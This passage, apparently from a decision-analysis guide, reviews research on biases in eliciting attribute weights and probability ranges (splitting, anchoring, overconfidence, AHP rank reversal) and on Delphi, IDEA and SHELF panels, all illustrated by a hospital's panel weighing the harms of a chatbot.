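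Asking about swings reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. According to Monat, the index in Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) was 0.12 for direct rating, 0.62 for swing weighting and between 0.63 and 0.78 for tradeoffs. Displaying the range beside an ordinary importance question may do nothing. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen showed the ranges to only some of the people making pairwise comparisons and found no difference in the weights. This was a weak test, though, because everyone saw the ranges in the other formats.

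Neglecting the range can be reasonable. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, suggest that people already have a plausible range in mind when they judge importance, so they see little reason to change their answer when the options change slightly. Monat therefore recommends fixing the ends of each scale at what the decision maker considers terrible and excellent, whatever the current options are, and then asking about plain importance.

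The hospital has fixed its scales too, but that removes the problem only if its idea of terrible matches the panel's, and most patients don't know whether 20 leaks per 1,000 attempts is a lot. Not knowing might even help, by making them pay more attention to the stated range than they would to a range of car prices. Monat describes six experiments by Beattie and Baron in which people responded to the range only once, when the scales were arbitrary and they could not relate them to anything they knew.

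### Splitting a category

A category tends to gain weight when the organizers divide it into parts. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight objectives described in more or less detail, and an objective received more total weight when it appeared as several items. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, gives an example from a later experiment. When people compared two categories directly, each got about half the weight on average. When people weighted four parts of one category alongside two parts of the other, the category with four parts got 0.64 of the weight.

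Individuals can differ a lot from these averages. One person in the same sample gave that category 0.77 in one version and 0.79 in the other, which is almost no bias. Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen (2001) found in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* that splitting a category lowered its weight for some people and raised it for others.

There are two main explanations. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, conjecture that people start by dividing the weight equally among the items they are shown and then adjust too little. With the hospital's four dimensions, privacy starts at 0.25. If the hospital splits privacy into leaked records and wrongly inferred diagnoses, there are five items at 0.20 each, so privacy's two items start at a combined 0.40.

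Pöyhönen's explanation is that people mostly use the numbers to rank items. Someone using swing weighting might give four items 100, 80, 60 and 40 points just to put them in order. If privacy comes second, its weight is 80/280, or 0.29. If privacy is split in two, the same person might give the five items 100, 80, 70, 60 and 40 points, and the two privacy items would have a combined weight of 150/350, or 0.43. The answers in Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's job experiment fit this explanation, since 62 percent of people used only multiples of ten in swing weighting and 44 percent did so in SMART.

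Asking only for rankings doesn't solve the problem, because the formula that converts ranks to weights produces the bias even for a perfectly consistent person. Suppose a lawyer's real weights are 0.45 for robustness, 0.35 for privacy, 0.12 for bias and 0.08 for toxicity. Privacy ranks second, so it gets a centroid weight of 0.27. If the hospital splits privacy into leaks, with a real weight of 0.20, and wrong inferences, with 0.15, the two parts rank second and third out of five and together get 0.41.

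Little evidence supports the remedies for splitting. Pöyhönen reports that teaching people about the method reduced the bias, but the groups were small and she calls the results very preliminary. Jacobi and Hobbs offer a statistical model that estimates and corrects for the tendency toward equal shares, which will help only if people do start from equal shares. The hospital can also ask for the weight of privacy both as a whole and in parts, to check whether the answers are consistent. This matters most for harms that published lists divide unevenly, as the MIT repository does with bias and privacy.

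### Drift toward equal weights

If people start from equal shares and adjust too little, their weights will be too equal even when nobody splits a category. *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2021) tested five weighting methods with 146 university students, who weighted the features of different kinds of public transport. The bias toward equal weights was weaker with the analytic hierarchy process and the best-worst method than with SMART, swing weighting and point allocation.

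Grouping the features and weighting the groups before the features inside them reduced the drift in all five formats. But the hospital would then have to decide which harms belong together. If it follows the MIT repository and puts bias and toxicity in one group, a panel member who starts from equal shares gives that group a third of the weight, so bias and toxicity each start at one sixth instead of one quarter.

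Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) point out in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* that averaging can also make weights look more equal than anyone thinks they should be. If a security officer splits the weight between privacy and robustness 0.8 to 0.2 and a clinician does the reverse, the average is 0.5 each. An organizer who saw only the average might attribute the equal weights to the question format, when they came from a real disagreement.

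### Anchors inside the question

Anchoring is people's tendency to shift a numerical judgment toward a number they saw earlier. It affects probability estimates too, but many weight questions contain an anchor themselves, such as the 100 points for the first item in swing weighting or the 10 points for the last item in SMART.

Rezaei and colleagues tested these two anchors in a 2022 experiment. They asked 146 students in Tehran, all familiar with weighting methods, to weight cost, travel time, environmental impact and comfort for a trip across the city, using SMART, swing weighting and the best-worst method in random order. About 55 percent gave scores below 50 in SMART, compared with about 17 percent in swing weighting. Among the 108 students who named the same most and least important features in both formats, the top feature's weight averaged 0.420 in SMART and 0.362 in swing weighting,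 while the bottom feature's averaged 0.068 in SMART and 0.128 in swing weighting. Anchoring would produce these differences. For example, someone who stays too close to 100 in swing weighting might give the least important feature 40 points instead of 20, which doubles its score relative to the top feature.

The proposed remedy is to use two opposite anchors. The best-worst method does this by comparing every item with both the top and the bottom item. Among the 84 students whose top and bottom features were the same in all three formats, the best-worst method gave the top feature an average weight of 0.555, compared with 0.425 for SMART and 0.367 for swing weighting. Rezaei and colleagues infer that the best-worst weights are less biased because they are more spread out. This follows only if the other formats' weights are too equal, and nobody knew the students' true weights.

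There is some evidence that SMART and swing weighting produce weights that are too equal. In an earlier experiment by Rezaei, which Rezaei and colleagues summarize, people used both methods to estimate quantities with known values. With each method, they gave too much weight to the smallest quantity and too little to the largest. But the best-worst method uses a scale from 1 to 9, which can widen the spread by itself. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen gave some people this scale for pairwise comparisons and others a "balanced" one, in which "strongly more important" counts as 2.33 instead of 5. The average ratio between the top two features was 3.8 or 3.9 with the 1-to-9 scale, depending on whether people saw the ranges, and 2.2 or 2.4 with the balanced one. In direct rating, the same groups gave ratios between 1.3 and 1.6. So the best-worst method may correct for weights that are too equal but also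 exaggerate the differences between them.

In tradeoff questions, the item that people adjust can act as an anchor, even though there is no starting score. When the nurse decides how far robustness must improve to match a full improvement in privacy, she starts from the worst level of robustness and may stop too soon, which would understate how much she values privacy. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, tested this on 336 people choosing an apartment by rent, commute and distance to the shops. The middle feature got an average weight of 0.272 when people adjusted their most important feature to match each of the others, and 0.331 when they adjusted the other features to match the least important one. For one person, the two weights differed by 0.66.

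Combining both sets of answers gave the middle feature a weight of about 0.30. Sun and colleagues count this as a reduction in bias, and it is a sensible compromise if the two errors are about the same size. If one is much larger, the combined weight will still be inaccurate.

Anchoring also affects the step before weighting, when the hospital asks what number of leaks is halfway in badness between 0 and 20. In an experiment with 320 people, *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (2025) found that the starting point shifted these midpoints and the options' final scores. Here both remedies, adding an opposite anchor and avoiding anchors, reduced the bias.

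### The dispute over the analytic hierarchy process

Critics of the analytic hierarchy process object that its standard question, which of two things is more important, doesn't state a range. They also object to the scale, which stops at 9. If the nurse thinks robustness is 5 times as important as bias, and bias 4 times as important as toxicity, she would need to answer 20 when comparing robustness with toxicity. People also seem to choose the words without much regard for the numbers behind them. In Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's experiment, people used "strongly more important" for 22 percent of comparisons when it counted as 5 and 18 percent when it counted as 2.33. They also cite an experiment with known weights in which the process was less accurate than a procedure similar to SMART.

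The longest argument is about rank reversal, in which adding an option changes the order of the existing ones. In its original form, the process also scores the options by pairwise comparison and rescales the scores on each dimension to sum to 1. Suppose the hospital cares only about bias and privacy, and equally about both. Model A is 3 times as good as Model B on bias, and Model B is 4 times as good as Model A on privacy. Model A then scores 0.75 on bias and 0.20 on privacy, an average of 0.475, and Model B wins with 0.525. Now a vendor offers Model C, an exact copy of Model B. The scores for Models A, B and C are in the proportions 3:1:1 on bias and 1:4:4 on privacy, so Model A now wins with an average of 0.356, against 0.322 for each of the other two.

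Saaty and other defenders replied that such reversals can be legitimate, because scarcity is sometimes part of an option's value. A rare stamp, for instance, loses value when someone finds a drawer full of copies. For cases where scarcity doesn't matter, they added an "ideal" mode, which divides the scores on each dimension by the best score instead of by the total. In the example, Model B then beats Model A by 0.667 to 0.625 whether or not the copy is included. Defenders also treat the process as a separate theory of measurement that needn't satisfy the axioms behind the weighted sum.

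The scarcity argument works for stamps but not for the hospital, since Model B protects patients equally well however many copies are for sale. The ideal mode prevents copies from reversing ranks, but ranks can still reverse when a new option sets a new best score on some dimension. The hospital can avoid the problem by using pairwise comparison only for the weights and scoring the models on its fixed scales, where a third model can't change the scores of the first two. It would still have to state the ranges when asking for weights, and it should probably use the balanced scale, which also produced more consistent answers in Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's experiment.

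### What to ask patients

Tradeoff questions are the best in theory, since the weights they produce respond most to the range and don't rely on anyone's notion of importance, but they are also the hardest to answer. Participants in Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's experiment asked for examples, especially for these questions, and were slightly less satisfied with the results than with those of direct rating, SMART or swing weighting. Of the 373 people who answered them, 35 gave an answer that implied zero weight for some feature. Another 36 were perfectly consistent, but only because they treated all features as equally important.

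Ranking is the easiest format, and it loses little information if most people's numbers express little more than a ranking anyway. In the same experiment, centroid weights, which are calculated from a ranking alone, gave the same top job as direct rating, SMART, swing weighting or tradeoffs for 76 to 78 percent of people. Any two of those four formats agreed on the top job for 80 to 86 percent.

The loss can still be serious for someone whose real weights are close together. Suppose a patient would give privacy 0.28, robustness 0.26, bias 0.24 and toxicity 0.22. With those weights, Model A wins 77.9 to 76.5. If the weights are derived only from her ranking, her narrow preference for privacy becomes a weight of 0.52, and Model B wins 79.9 to 71.6.

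Swing weighting is a reasonable compromise for the hospital's patients. They rank four described improvements, as they would for centroid weights, and then give three numbers. If a patient finds the numbers too difficult, also asking whether the last improvement is worth nearly as much as the first or only a small fraction of it would identify the case above. Patients may find any of these formats harder than the experiments suggest, because many participants were students, and those in Tehran already knew the methods.

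## Overconfidence and anchoring in stated probabilities

Besides weighing swings and tradeoffs, the panel has to estimate facts, such as how many leaks will happen in a year and how many patients' records each will expose. Questions like these have checkable answers, and researchers have counted how often people get them right.

Errors in these estimates carry over to the weights. Suppose a security officer is 90 percent sure that there will be 15 to 25 leaks a year, but her knowledge justifies only a range of 5 to 60. If there are also 4 biased decisions a year, each as bad as 5 leaks, the hospital will put the weight on privacy between 0.43 and 0.56, when the wider range of leaks gives a weight between 0.20 and 0.75.

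### Three kinds of overconfidence

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy distinguish three things that researchers call overconfidence. Overestimation is rating one's own performance too highly, such as believing one got 5 of 10 quiz questions right after getting 3. Overplacement is an unjustified belief that one is better than others. Overprecision is too much certainty that one's beliefs are accurate, which leads people to give intervals that are too narrow.

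Overprecision is the kind of overconfidence that matters for the hospital's estimates, because narrow intervals make the weights look more settled than they are. Moore and Healy found that people facing a hard task tend to think they are worse at it than others, but that overprecision is more persistent than the other two kinds. So even a patient who says "I'm no expert" may still give a range that is far too narrow.

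### How often intervals contain the truth

*Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reviews experiments in which 90 percent intervals typically contained the true value 30 to 60 percent of the time. Most such experiments asked students about things they had no reason to know, like the gestation period of an elephant. McKenzie and colleagues therefore asked 40 questions of 43 information technology (IT) professionals and 92 students at UC San Diego. Half the questions were about the IT industry and half were about the university, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other.

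In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts (including epidemiologists, statisticians and clinicians) and 2,086 members of the public for 75 percent intervals on deaths, infections and two fatality rates by the end of the year. They published the results in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021). In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey analyzed more than 13,300 stock market return forecasts that executives made over ten years.

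| Who gave the intervals | Stated confidence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals and students, percentages in their own field | 90% | 44% |
| The same people, percentages in the other field | 90% | 41% |
| The same people, quantities in their own field | 90% | 43% |
| The same people, quantities in the other field | 90% | 36% |
| Experts on the pandemic | 75% | 36% to 57%, depending on the question |
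| The public on the pandemic | 75% | 8% to 20%, depending on the question |
| Executives on the stock market | 80% | 36% |

The pandemic and stock market results are weaker evidence than the sample sizes suggest, because everyone was forecasting the same few events, and a single surprise can put the outcome outside most of the intervals. The experts' median forecast for British deaths was 30,000, and the official count reached 75,346. General optimism can't explain all the misses, because the experts' median for the worldwide fatality rate was 10 deaths per 1,000 infections, more than twice the later estimate of 4.55.

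Experts clearly beat the public on the pandemic, but expertise made little difference in McKenzie and colleagues' experiment. The experts' intervals were centered closer to the truth, which made them more likely to contain it. On the percentage questions they were also narrower, which made them less likely to contain it, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The hospital should still ask its security staff about leaks, since their best guesses will probably be closest, but it has little reason to trust their ranges more than other people's. Most people would expect experts' ranges to be more reliable. When McKenzie and colleagues described the percentage questions to another 136 students, the students predicted that 75 percent of the experts' intervals would contain the truth, but only 44 percent did.

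### Why the intervals are too narrow

A forecast of next year's leaks involves two kinds of uncertainty. Even if the security officer knew that the chatbot leaks 20 times in an average year, the count would vary by chance. If leaks happen independently, the count would fall between 13 and 28 in about 93 percent of years. But she doesn't know the average. If she thinks 10, 20 and 40 are equally plausible, she needs a range of 7 to 47 to have about the same chance of including the actual count.

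People seem to account for chance variation fairly well but neglect their own ignorance. In *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) asked questions such as how long a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia spends commuting. People gave distributions roughly as concentrated as the real ones, but they should have made them wider because they might have had the wrong distribution in mind. They knew that they lacked knowledge but did not know how to turn this into a wider distribution. Soll and colleagues quote an earlier appeal by Alpert and Raiffa to their subjects, "For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!", but such an appeal doesn't help people work out how far to spread them. (A fractile is a value with a stated share of the probability below it.)

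### Anchoring on a number in the question

An interval can also miss the true value because it is in the wrong place. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent for people who saw 10 and 45 percent for people who saw 65.

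Later research confirms that anchoring effects are usually large. The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results and finds an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). At that size, about 80 percent of people who see a high number answer above the average of those who see a low one. The effect remains large after correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

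The anchoring effect varies widely between experiments. It tends to be weaker when the number is random, like the one on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel, or on a different scale from the answer. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of the prices at which people would buy or sell something and found a moderate effect, smaller than early reports suggested. Numbers that happen to be nearby may have no effect. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* reports a failed replication with an effect of 0.04 standard deviations. The hospital should therefore worry about the figures in its questions and briefing papers, and can ignore incidental numbers such as the room number.

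Evidence is mixed on whether expertise reduces anchoring. The textbook chapter *Anchoring effect* describes an experiment in which prosecutors' sentencing demands influenced trial judges who averaged more than 15 years of experience. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, found less anchoring among people who felt they knew more about the subject. The experiment didn't manipulate how knowledgeable people felt, so some other trait may explain the difference.

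The same experiment found that debiasing reduced anchoring, while paying for accuracy had little effect. The meta-analysis links incentives to smaller anchoring effects, but it compares studies that may differ in other ways, so the experiment is better evidence on this point. A warning alone may not be enough, since Röseler, Weber and colleagues, in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, cite a replication in which forewarning people made no difference. Their own analysis of more than 50,000 estimates suggests that nobody can reliably measure how prone an individual is to anchoring, so the hospital can't screen its panel for it either.

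Moving toward a number is sometimes reasonable, because the number can be evidence. If the vendor reports 2 leaks per 1,000 attempts, a panel member should take that into account, even if the vendor has an interest in a low figure. The hospital can ask for estimates before and after showing the vendor's report to see how much the report changes them. The second estimates may change too little, because people also anchor on their own first answers.

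### The four-step question

Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, developed a format with four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

In the older three-question version, the organizers fix the confidence level in advance, say at 80 percent, and people give a range to match it. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found less overconfidence with the four-question version.

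A likely reason is that people are better at judging a given range than at producing one. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) describes earlier experiments in which some people produced 90 percent intervals and others estimated how likely those intervals were to contain the truth. The second group's estimates were below 90 percent.

The format also lets people choose a moderate confidence level, which may be easier to get right. Budescu and Du found in 2007 that 90 percent intervals were too narrow, 70 percent intervals about right and 50 percent intervals too wide. But moderate levels can also be miscalibrated, as were the pandemic experts' 75 percent intervals and the executives' 80 percent intervals.

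Panel members will choose different levels, so the hospital has to convert their ranges before comparing them. Suppose a nurse expects at least 6 leaks a year and at most 48, with a best guess of 20, and is 70 percent confident in the range. The simplest conversion to a 90 percent interval multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/70:

lower end = 20 − (20 − 6)·(90/70) = 2

upper end = 20 + (48 − 20)·(90/70) = 56

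This assumes the range grows in proportion to the confidence. By the same formula, the nurse's 100 percent interval runs from 0 to 60, which treats a 61st leak as impossible, though she never said that. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve on each side of the best guess, the distances from that guess to the two ends should grow by a factor of about 1.59 instead of 1.29. The upper end is then 64, and the lower end falls below zero and must be cut off at zero. If the logarithm of the count follows a bell curve instead, which rules out negative numbers, the interval is 3 to 80. So the upper end may be 56, 64 or 80, depending on an assumption the nurse knows nothing about. Asking her directly how many leaks would astonish her could help the hospital choose.

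The conversion also assumes that her stated 70 percent is accurate. If ranges like hers contain the truth only 40 percent of the time, the proportional rule implies that the stretched ranges will contain it about 51 percent of the time.

Ranges are also a problem for one-off events, such as whether the chatbot will cause a patient's death in its first year. The best guess is already a probability, say 3 percent, and a range of 1 to 10 percent around it has no clear meaning because the event will either happen or not. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, would still ask for the range but use only the best guess in calculations. They suggest that giving a range may make people think about why their best guess could be wrong, though they call this a sensible intuition that nobody has tested enough. Where possible, they prefer to ask about frequency, such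 as how many of 1,000 conversations will include a dangerous answer.

### A probability for every bin

Haran and colleagues proposed dividing the range of possible answers into bins and asking people for the probability of each, with the probabilities adding up to 100 percent. The organizers then start from the most likely bin and add neighboring bins until the total reaches 90 percent. In three experiments, the resulting intervals contained the truth more often than 90 percent intervals that people stated directly. The rates were 88 versus 74 percent for the temperature in Pittsburgh a month later, 74 versus 29 percent for the temperature in Washington, and 77 versus 54 percent for the years in which US presidents were first elected.

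In *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2023) suspected that the layout was responsible for some of this, since people may put a few percent in a bin they consider impossible just because it is there. To avoid the problem, they had everyone make a best guess, for example about how many points a football team would score, and then had only some people fill in bins. Everyone then rated their confidence in the guess on the same scales. Hu and Simmons expected the bins to lower confidence. Across ten preregistered studies, the bins sometimes made no difference and usually raised confidence, apparently because people who spread probability around their guess became surer of it.

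Haran and colleagues did find evidence of a real change in thinking. After filling in bins for some presidents, people gave ordinary intervals for other presidents that averaged about 21 years wide, compared with 16 years for people who had not yet used bins. Hu and Simmons could not replicate this in what they consider a cleaner test.

The hospital might accept the wider intervals anyway, since it needs ranges that contain the truth more than it needs panel members to be less sure of themselves. But if the bin layout produces some of the width, the hospital partly determines the answer when it chooses the bins. In the Washington experiment, people who saw 20 bins gave some probability to 6.4 of them on average, compared with 4.2 for people who saw 10 bins. Because the 20 bins were smaller, the finer scale still led to narrower intervals. Haran and colleagues also note that people may take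 the end bins as a hint about where the organizers expect the answer to lie.

A scale can act as an anchor, and this can greatly distort estimates of severity. Suppose the hospital asks how many patients a leak would expose, and the bins are 1 to 10, 11 to 100, 101 to 1,000, 1,001 to 10,000 and more than 10,000. A lawyer who puts 5 percent in the top bin to avoid leaving it empty adds at least 500 patients to the expected size of the leak. If the top bin were "more than 20", the same 5 percent might add only one. The hospital can reduce this risk by asking for the highest plausible number before showing the bins, and by saying that zero percent is an acceptable answer for any bin.

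People can also make a series of choices on a computer, which then works out the range their choices don't rule out. This avoids both bins and direct estimates. *More-Or-Less Elicitation* compared this method with eight formats that ask for values directly. In four experiments, the method greatly reduced overconfidence and produced more accurate best guesses. It requires software, which the hospital would have to set up for a panel of twelve.

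### Extremes first, and reasons for being wrong

If people anchor on their own best guess and move too little from it, asking for the lowest and highest values first should widen the range. The four-step question uses this order, but the evidence for it is mixed. Russo and Schoemaker (1992) found the expected effect, while Block and Harper (1991) and Juslin and colleagues (1999) found the opposite. Block and Harper used paper booklets, so they couldn't be sure that people answered in the printed order. Starting with the extremes takes no extra effort, but the hospital shouldn't rely on it to widen the range.

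Asking for the two ends of an interval separately also makes people modestly less overconfident than asking for the interval in a single question. Soll and Klayman found this in 2004 experiments, summarized by Haran and colleagues, that asked for a number the true value had a 90 percent chance of exceeding and then for a number it had a 90 percent chance of falling below. Together the two answers make an 80 percent interval.

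Panel members can also look for reasons why they might be wrong. In an experiment by Koriat and colleagues, people chose between two answers to a question and rated their confidence. They were less confident if they first had to consider evidence against their choice. But Hu and Simmons tried several ways of lowering people's confidence in their predictions, and each either had no effect or backfired. A specific request from the hospital would probably work better than general advice to be humble. Before members give a range, the hospital could ask each of them to write down one way leaks could turn out far more common than their best guess and one way they could turn out far rarer.

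### Training with feedback

Most guides to elicitation recommend training, usually with practice questions and feedback. Hanea and colleagues report that this advice comes from experience and that, apart from some experiments on undergraduates, no formal study has shown that such training works for expert panels.

McKenzie and colleagues describe the most encouraging case, a 1982 experiment in which professional auditors estimated account balances. The auditors' 98 percent intervals contained the true value 93 percent of the time. They had received detailed training and a chance to revise their answers. However, the experiment had no untrained group for comparison, and auditors estimate such balances for a living, so the training may explain only part of the result.

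People seem to improve their calibration slowly from experience alone. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) tracked 14,800 forecasts of stock returns by chief financial officers over 12 years. After the market moved outside an officer's range, the officer's next range was considerably wider, but the ranges were still far too narrow overall. Each forecast covered a full year, so the officers had to wait that long to see how accurate it was, while practice questions give feedback within minutes.

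Even a short practice round can expose serious overconfidence. Suppose the hospital asks each panel member for 90 percent intervals on ten quantities it can look up, such as last month's missed appointments. A well-calibrated member has a 7 percent chance of giving seven or fewer intervals that contain the true value, while a member whose intervals contain it half the time has about a 95 percent chance.

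## Running a panel: Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

The hospital's twelve panel members know different things about leaks. The security staff know how attackers extract records, and the nurses know what patients are likely to type into a chatbot. A meeting would let them share this knowledge, but *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) lists three problems with meetings: whoever talks most has a lot of influence, though how much people talk has little to do with how much they know; much of the conversation serves the members' own interests; and people feel pressure to agree.

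Delphi, IDEA and SHELF are procedures for sharing knowledge while limiting these problems. They differ mainly in what panel members see of one another's answers and whether they must agree on a joint answer. Suppose the hospital asks how many leaks the chatbot will have in a year, and the members' first answers are 4, 8, 10, 12, 15, 18, 22, 25, 30, 40, 60 and 200.

### Delphi

In a Delphi panel, the members never meet. Each fills in a questionnaire alone, and the organizers calculate the median answer and the quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers. In the second round, each member of the hospital's panel would see, without names, that the median was 20 and the middle half ran from 11 to 35, and could then change her answer. In many versions, members whose answers fall outside the middle half also write down their reasons, which the organizers edit and circulate in the next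 round. After the last round, the median becomes the panel's answer, even if the members still disagree.

Dalkey developed the method with Olaf Helmer at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He wanted anonymity to reduce the influence of dominant people, limited feedback to keep out irrelevant talk, and the median to relieve the pressure to agree. But members can't ask one another what they meant. If the lawyer who answered 200 counted every exposed patient as a separate leak, he can't tell from a median of 20 that this is why his answer differs. He may also anchor on 20, moving toward it merely because he has seen it.

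In 1968 Dalkey's team tested Delphi on students, mostly from UCLA, with almanac questions such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. The team recorded whether each group's median moved closer to the true value.

| What happened between two estimates | Closer | Same | Further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members saw the median and quartiles (11 groups) | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| Members thought again after a day, without feedback | 9 | 2 | 9 |
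| Members thought again after half an hour, without feedback | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Members discussed the questions in twos and threes | 9 | 3 | 8 |

Feedback helped more often than it hurt, though the gains were usually small, and reconsidering without it did not help. When the two groups without feedback later received it, one improved (9 medians moved closer and 5 further away) and the other did not (6 closer and 6 further away). To compare questionnaires with meetings, ten graduate students answered half of 20 questions in face-to-face groups of five and half by questionnaire. The questionnaire median was more accurate on 13 questions and the meeting's answer on 7, a difference that could easily be chance.

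Later experiments mostly favor Delphi too. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed them and counted which method was more accurate in each. Delphi beat simply pooling answers from people who never interact by 12 studies to 2, with 2 ties, and beat ordinary discussion groups by 5 to 1, also with 2 ties. It had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. These counts don't show how large the differences in accuracy were.

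Rowe and Wright add that laboratory versions of Delphi differ from the original idea in important ways, including how much the panelists know and what feedback they get. They think an ideally run Delphi panel might do better than the experiments suggest. The same differences also make it hard to predict how well any real panel will do. An editorial *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* notes that validation studies are few and often don't describe the relevant conditions, so it is hard to tell which parts of the procedure improve accuracy.

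### Learning or conformity

Suppose every member of the hospital's panel moves halfway toward the median of 20 in the second round. The middle half of the answers narrows from 11–35 to 15.5–27.5, so the panel looks much surer, but the median is still 20. If the chatbot then leaks 60 times, the median was too low by 40 in both rounds.

Dalkey's students did something close to this. The further a student's first answer was from the median, the more they changed it. Among students equally far from the median, those further from the truth changed their answers more, so the second round brought out some knowledge that the first had missed. But the "pull of the median", as Dalkey calls it, was much stronger than the pull of the true answer. The answers also converged more than they improved, so for the same amount of spread, the group's error was larger in the second round. An organizer who uses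 the spread to judge how far to trust a panel should therefore use the first-round spread.

Conformity can still make a panel more accurate if the people who know less do most of the conforming. Dalkey found that students who kept their first answers tended to have been more accurate than those who changed them. Suppose four panel members with an average of 40 keep their answers, while the other eight, with an average of 16, move halfway toward the panel's average of 24. The new average is about 27. The change improves the estimate if the four kept their answers because they knew more, but worsens it if they were only more stubborn. This process explains only part of the gain in Dalkey's data. The number of cases in which the whole group was more accurate than the people who kept their answers rose from 94 to 125 after the second round, which convergence alone could not have produced.

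Dalkey also suggested a weaker form of feedback, which he planned to test. Each member would learn only where her answer ranked, for example that it was higher than 90 percent of the others, and would not see the median. This would give her a reason to reconsider without giving her a number to move toward.

### IDEA

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It grew out of biosecurity work for the Australian government. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) describes the steps, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) follows them for AI risks.

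After an introductory call, each member investigates the questions alone and answers them in the four-step format. Members may consult any source and anyone outside the panel, but not one another. The organizers withhold their background data until this round ends so that nobody anchors on it. After the round, the organizers convert all the ranges to the same confidence level and send everyone a graph with each member's best guess and range, labelled by code name, along with the panel's average and any comments.

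The members then discuss the graph by email, by phone or in person. A facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true number that high or that low. On the hospital's panel, the lawyer would find out during this discussion that he had been counting patients instead of leaks. Finally, everyone answers again in private, and the organizers average the answers.

The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and bring out evidence, and the second answer is private so that people don't have to give in to a senior colleague. But the graph shows every member's answer, so it contains more potential anchors than Delphi's feedback. Members who meet in person may also have to reveal which answer is theirs.

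Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested whether people's second answers are better than their first. They asked 76 people questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would count on one reef, and could later check the answers to 13 questions. Of the 44 people who changed any best guesses, 36 became more accurate overall. The groups' 80 percent ranges contained the true value for a median of 69 percent of questions in the first round and 77 percent in the second, a gain of one question out of 13.

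The groups' best guesses improved less clearly. When a group's average changed, it moved closer to the truth only 52 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 44 to 60), even though six of the eight groups became slightly more accurate overall. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues report that one group's average estimate of starfish density fell from 10.16 to 0.32 after the discussion, when the true value was 0.14. All but one of the members had said 0.5 or less from the start, so using the median would have avoided the error without any discussion.

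IDEA groups gave probabilities for geopolitical events in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues report in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that most participants who changed their minds moved toward what happened. Participants who commented and shared more material also had better Brier scores, though keen participants may simply be better forecasters.

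Neither study had a control group that answered twice without discussion or feedback. Dalkey's students gained nothing from thinking again, which suggests that something other than rethinking caused the improvement under IDEA. But the students had only their memories, whereas the reef participants had weeks to look things up.

The reef study found little sign of conformity. Participants changed a median of only 3 of their 13 best guesses, and Hemming, Walshe and colleagues conclude that participants anchored on their own first answers. A second round can therefore fail because people change their answers too little or too much. The study also suggests that the hospital's panel is large enough. The average of the answers from all 58 people who finished was no more accurate than that of a typical group of five to nine. The main reason to recruit ten to twelve is that about a quarter of participants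 dropped out.

### SHELF

Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, at the University of Sheffield. Members of a SHELF panel work out a single probability distribution together as their answer.

Each member first gives her own distribution without discussing it. She may name the three values that divide the possible numbers of leaks into four equally likely ranges, or she may place counters in bins, which SHELF users call the roulette method. The facilitator shows the panel all the distributions, and the members explain why theirs differ. The panel then agrees on a few probabilities, such as the chance of more than 30 leaks. The facilitator fits a curve to these probabilities and lets the members check what it implies.

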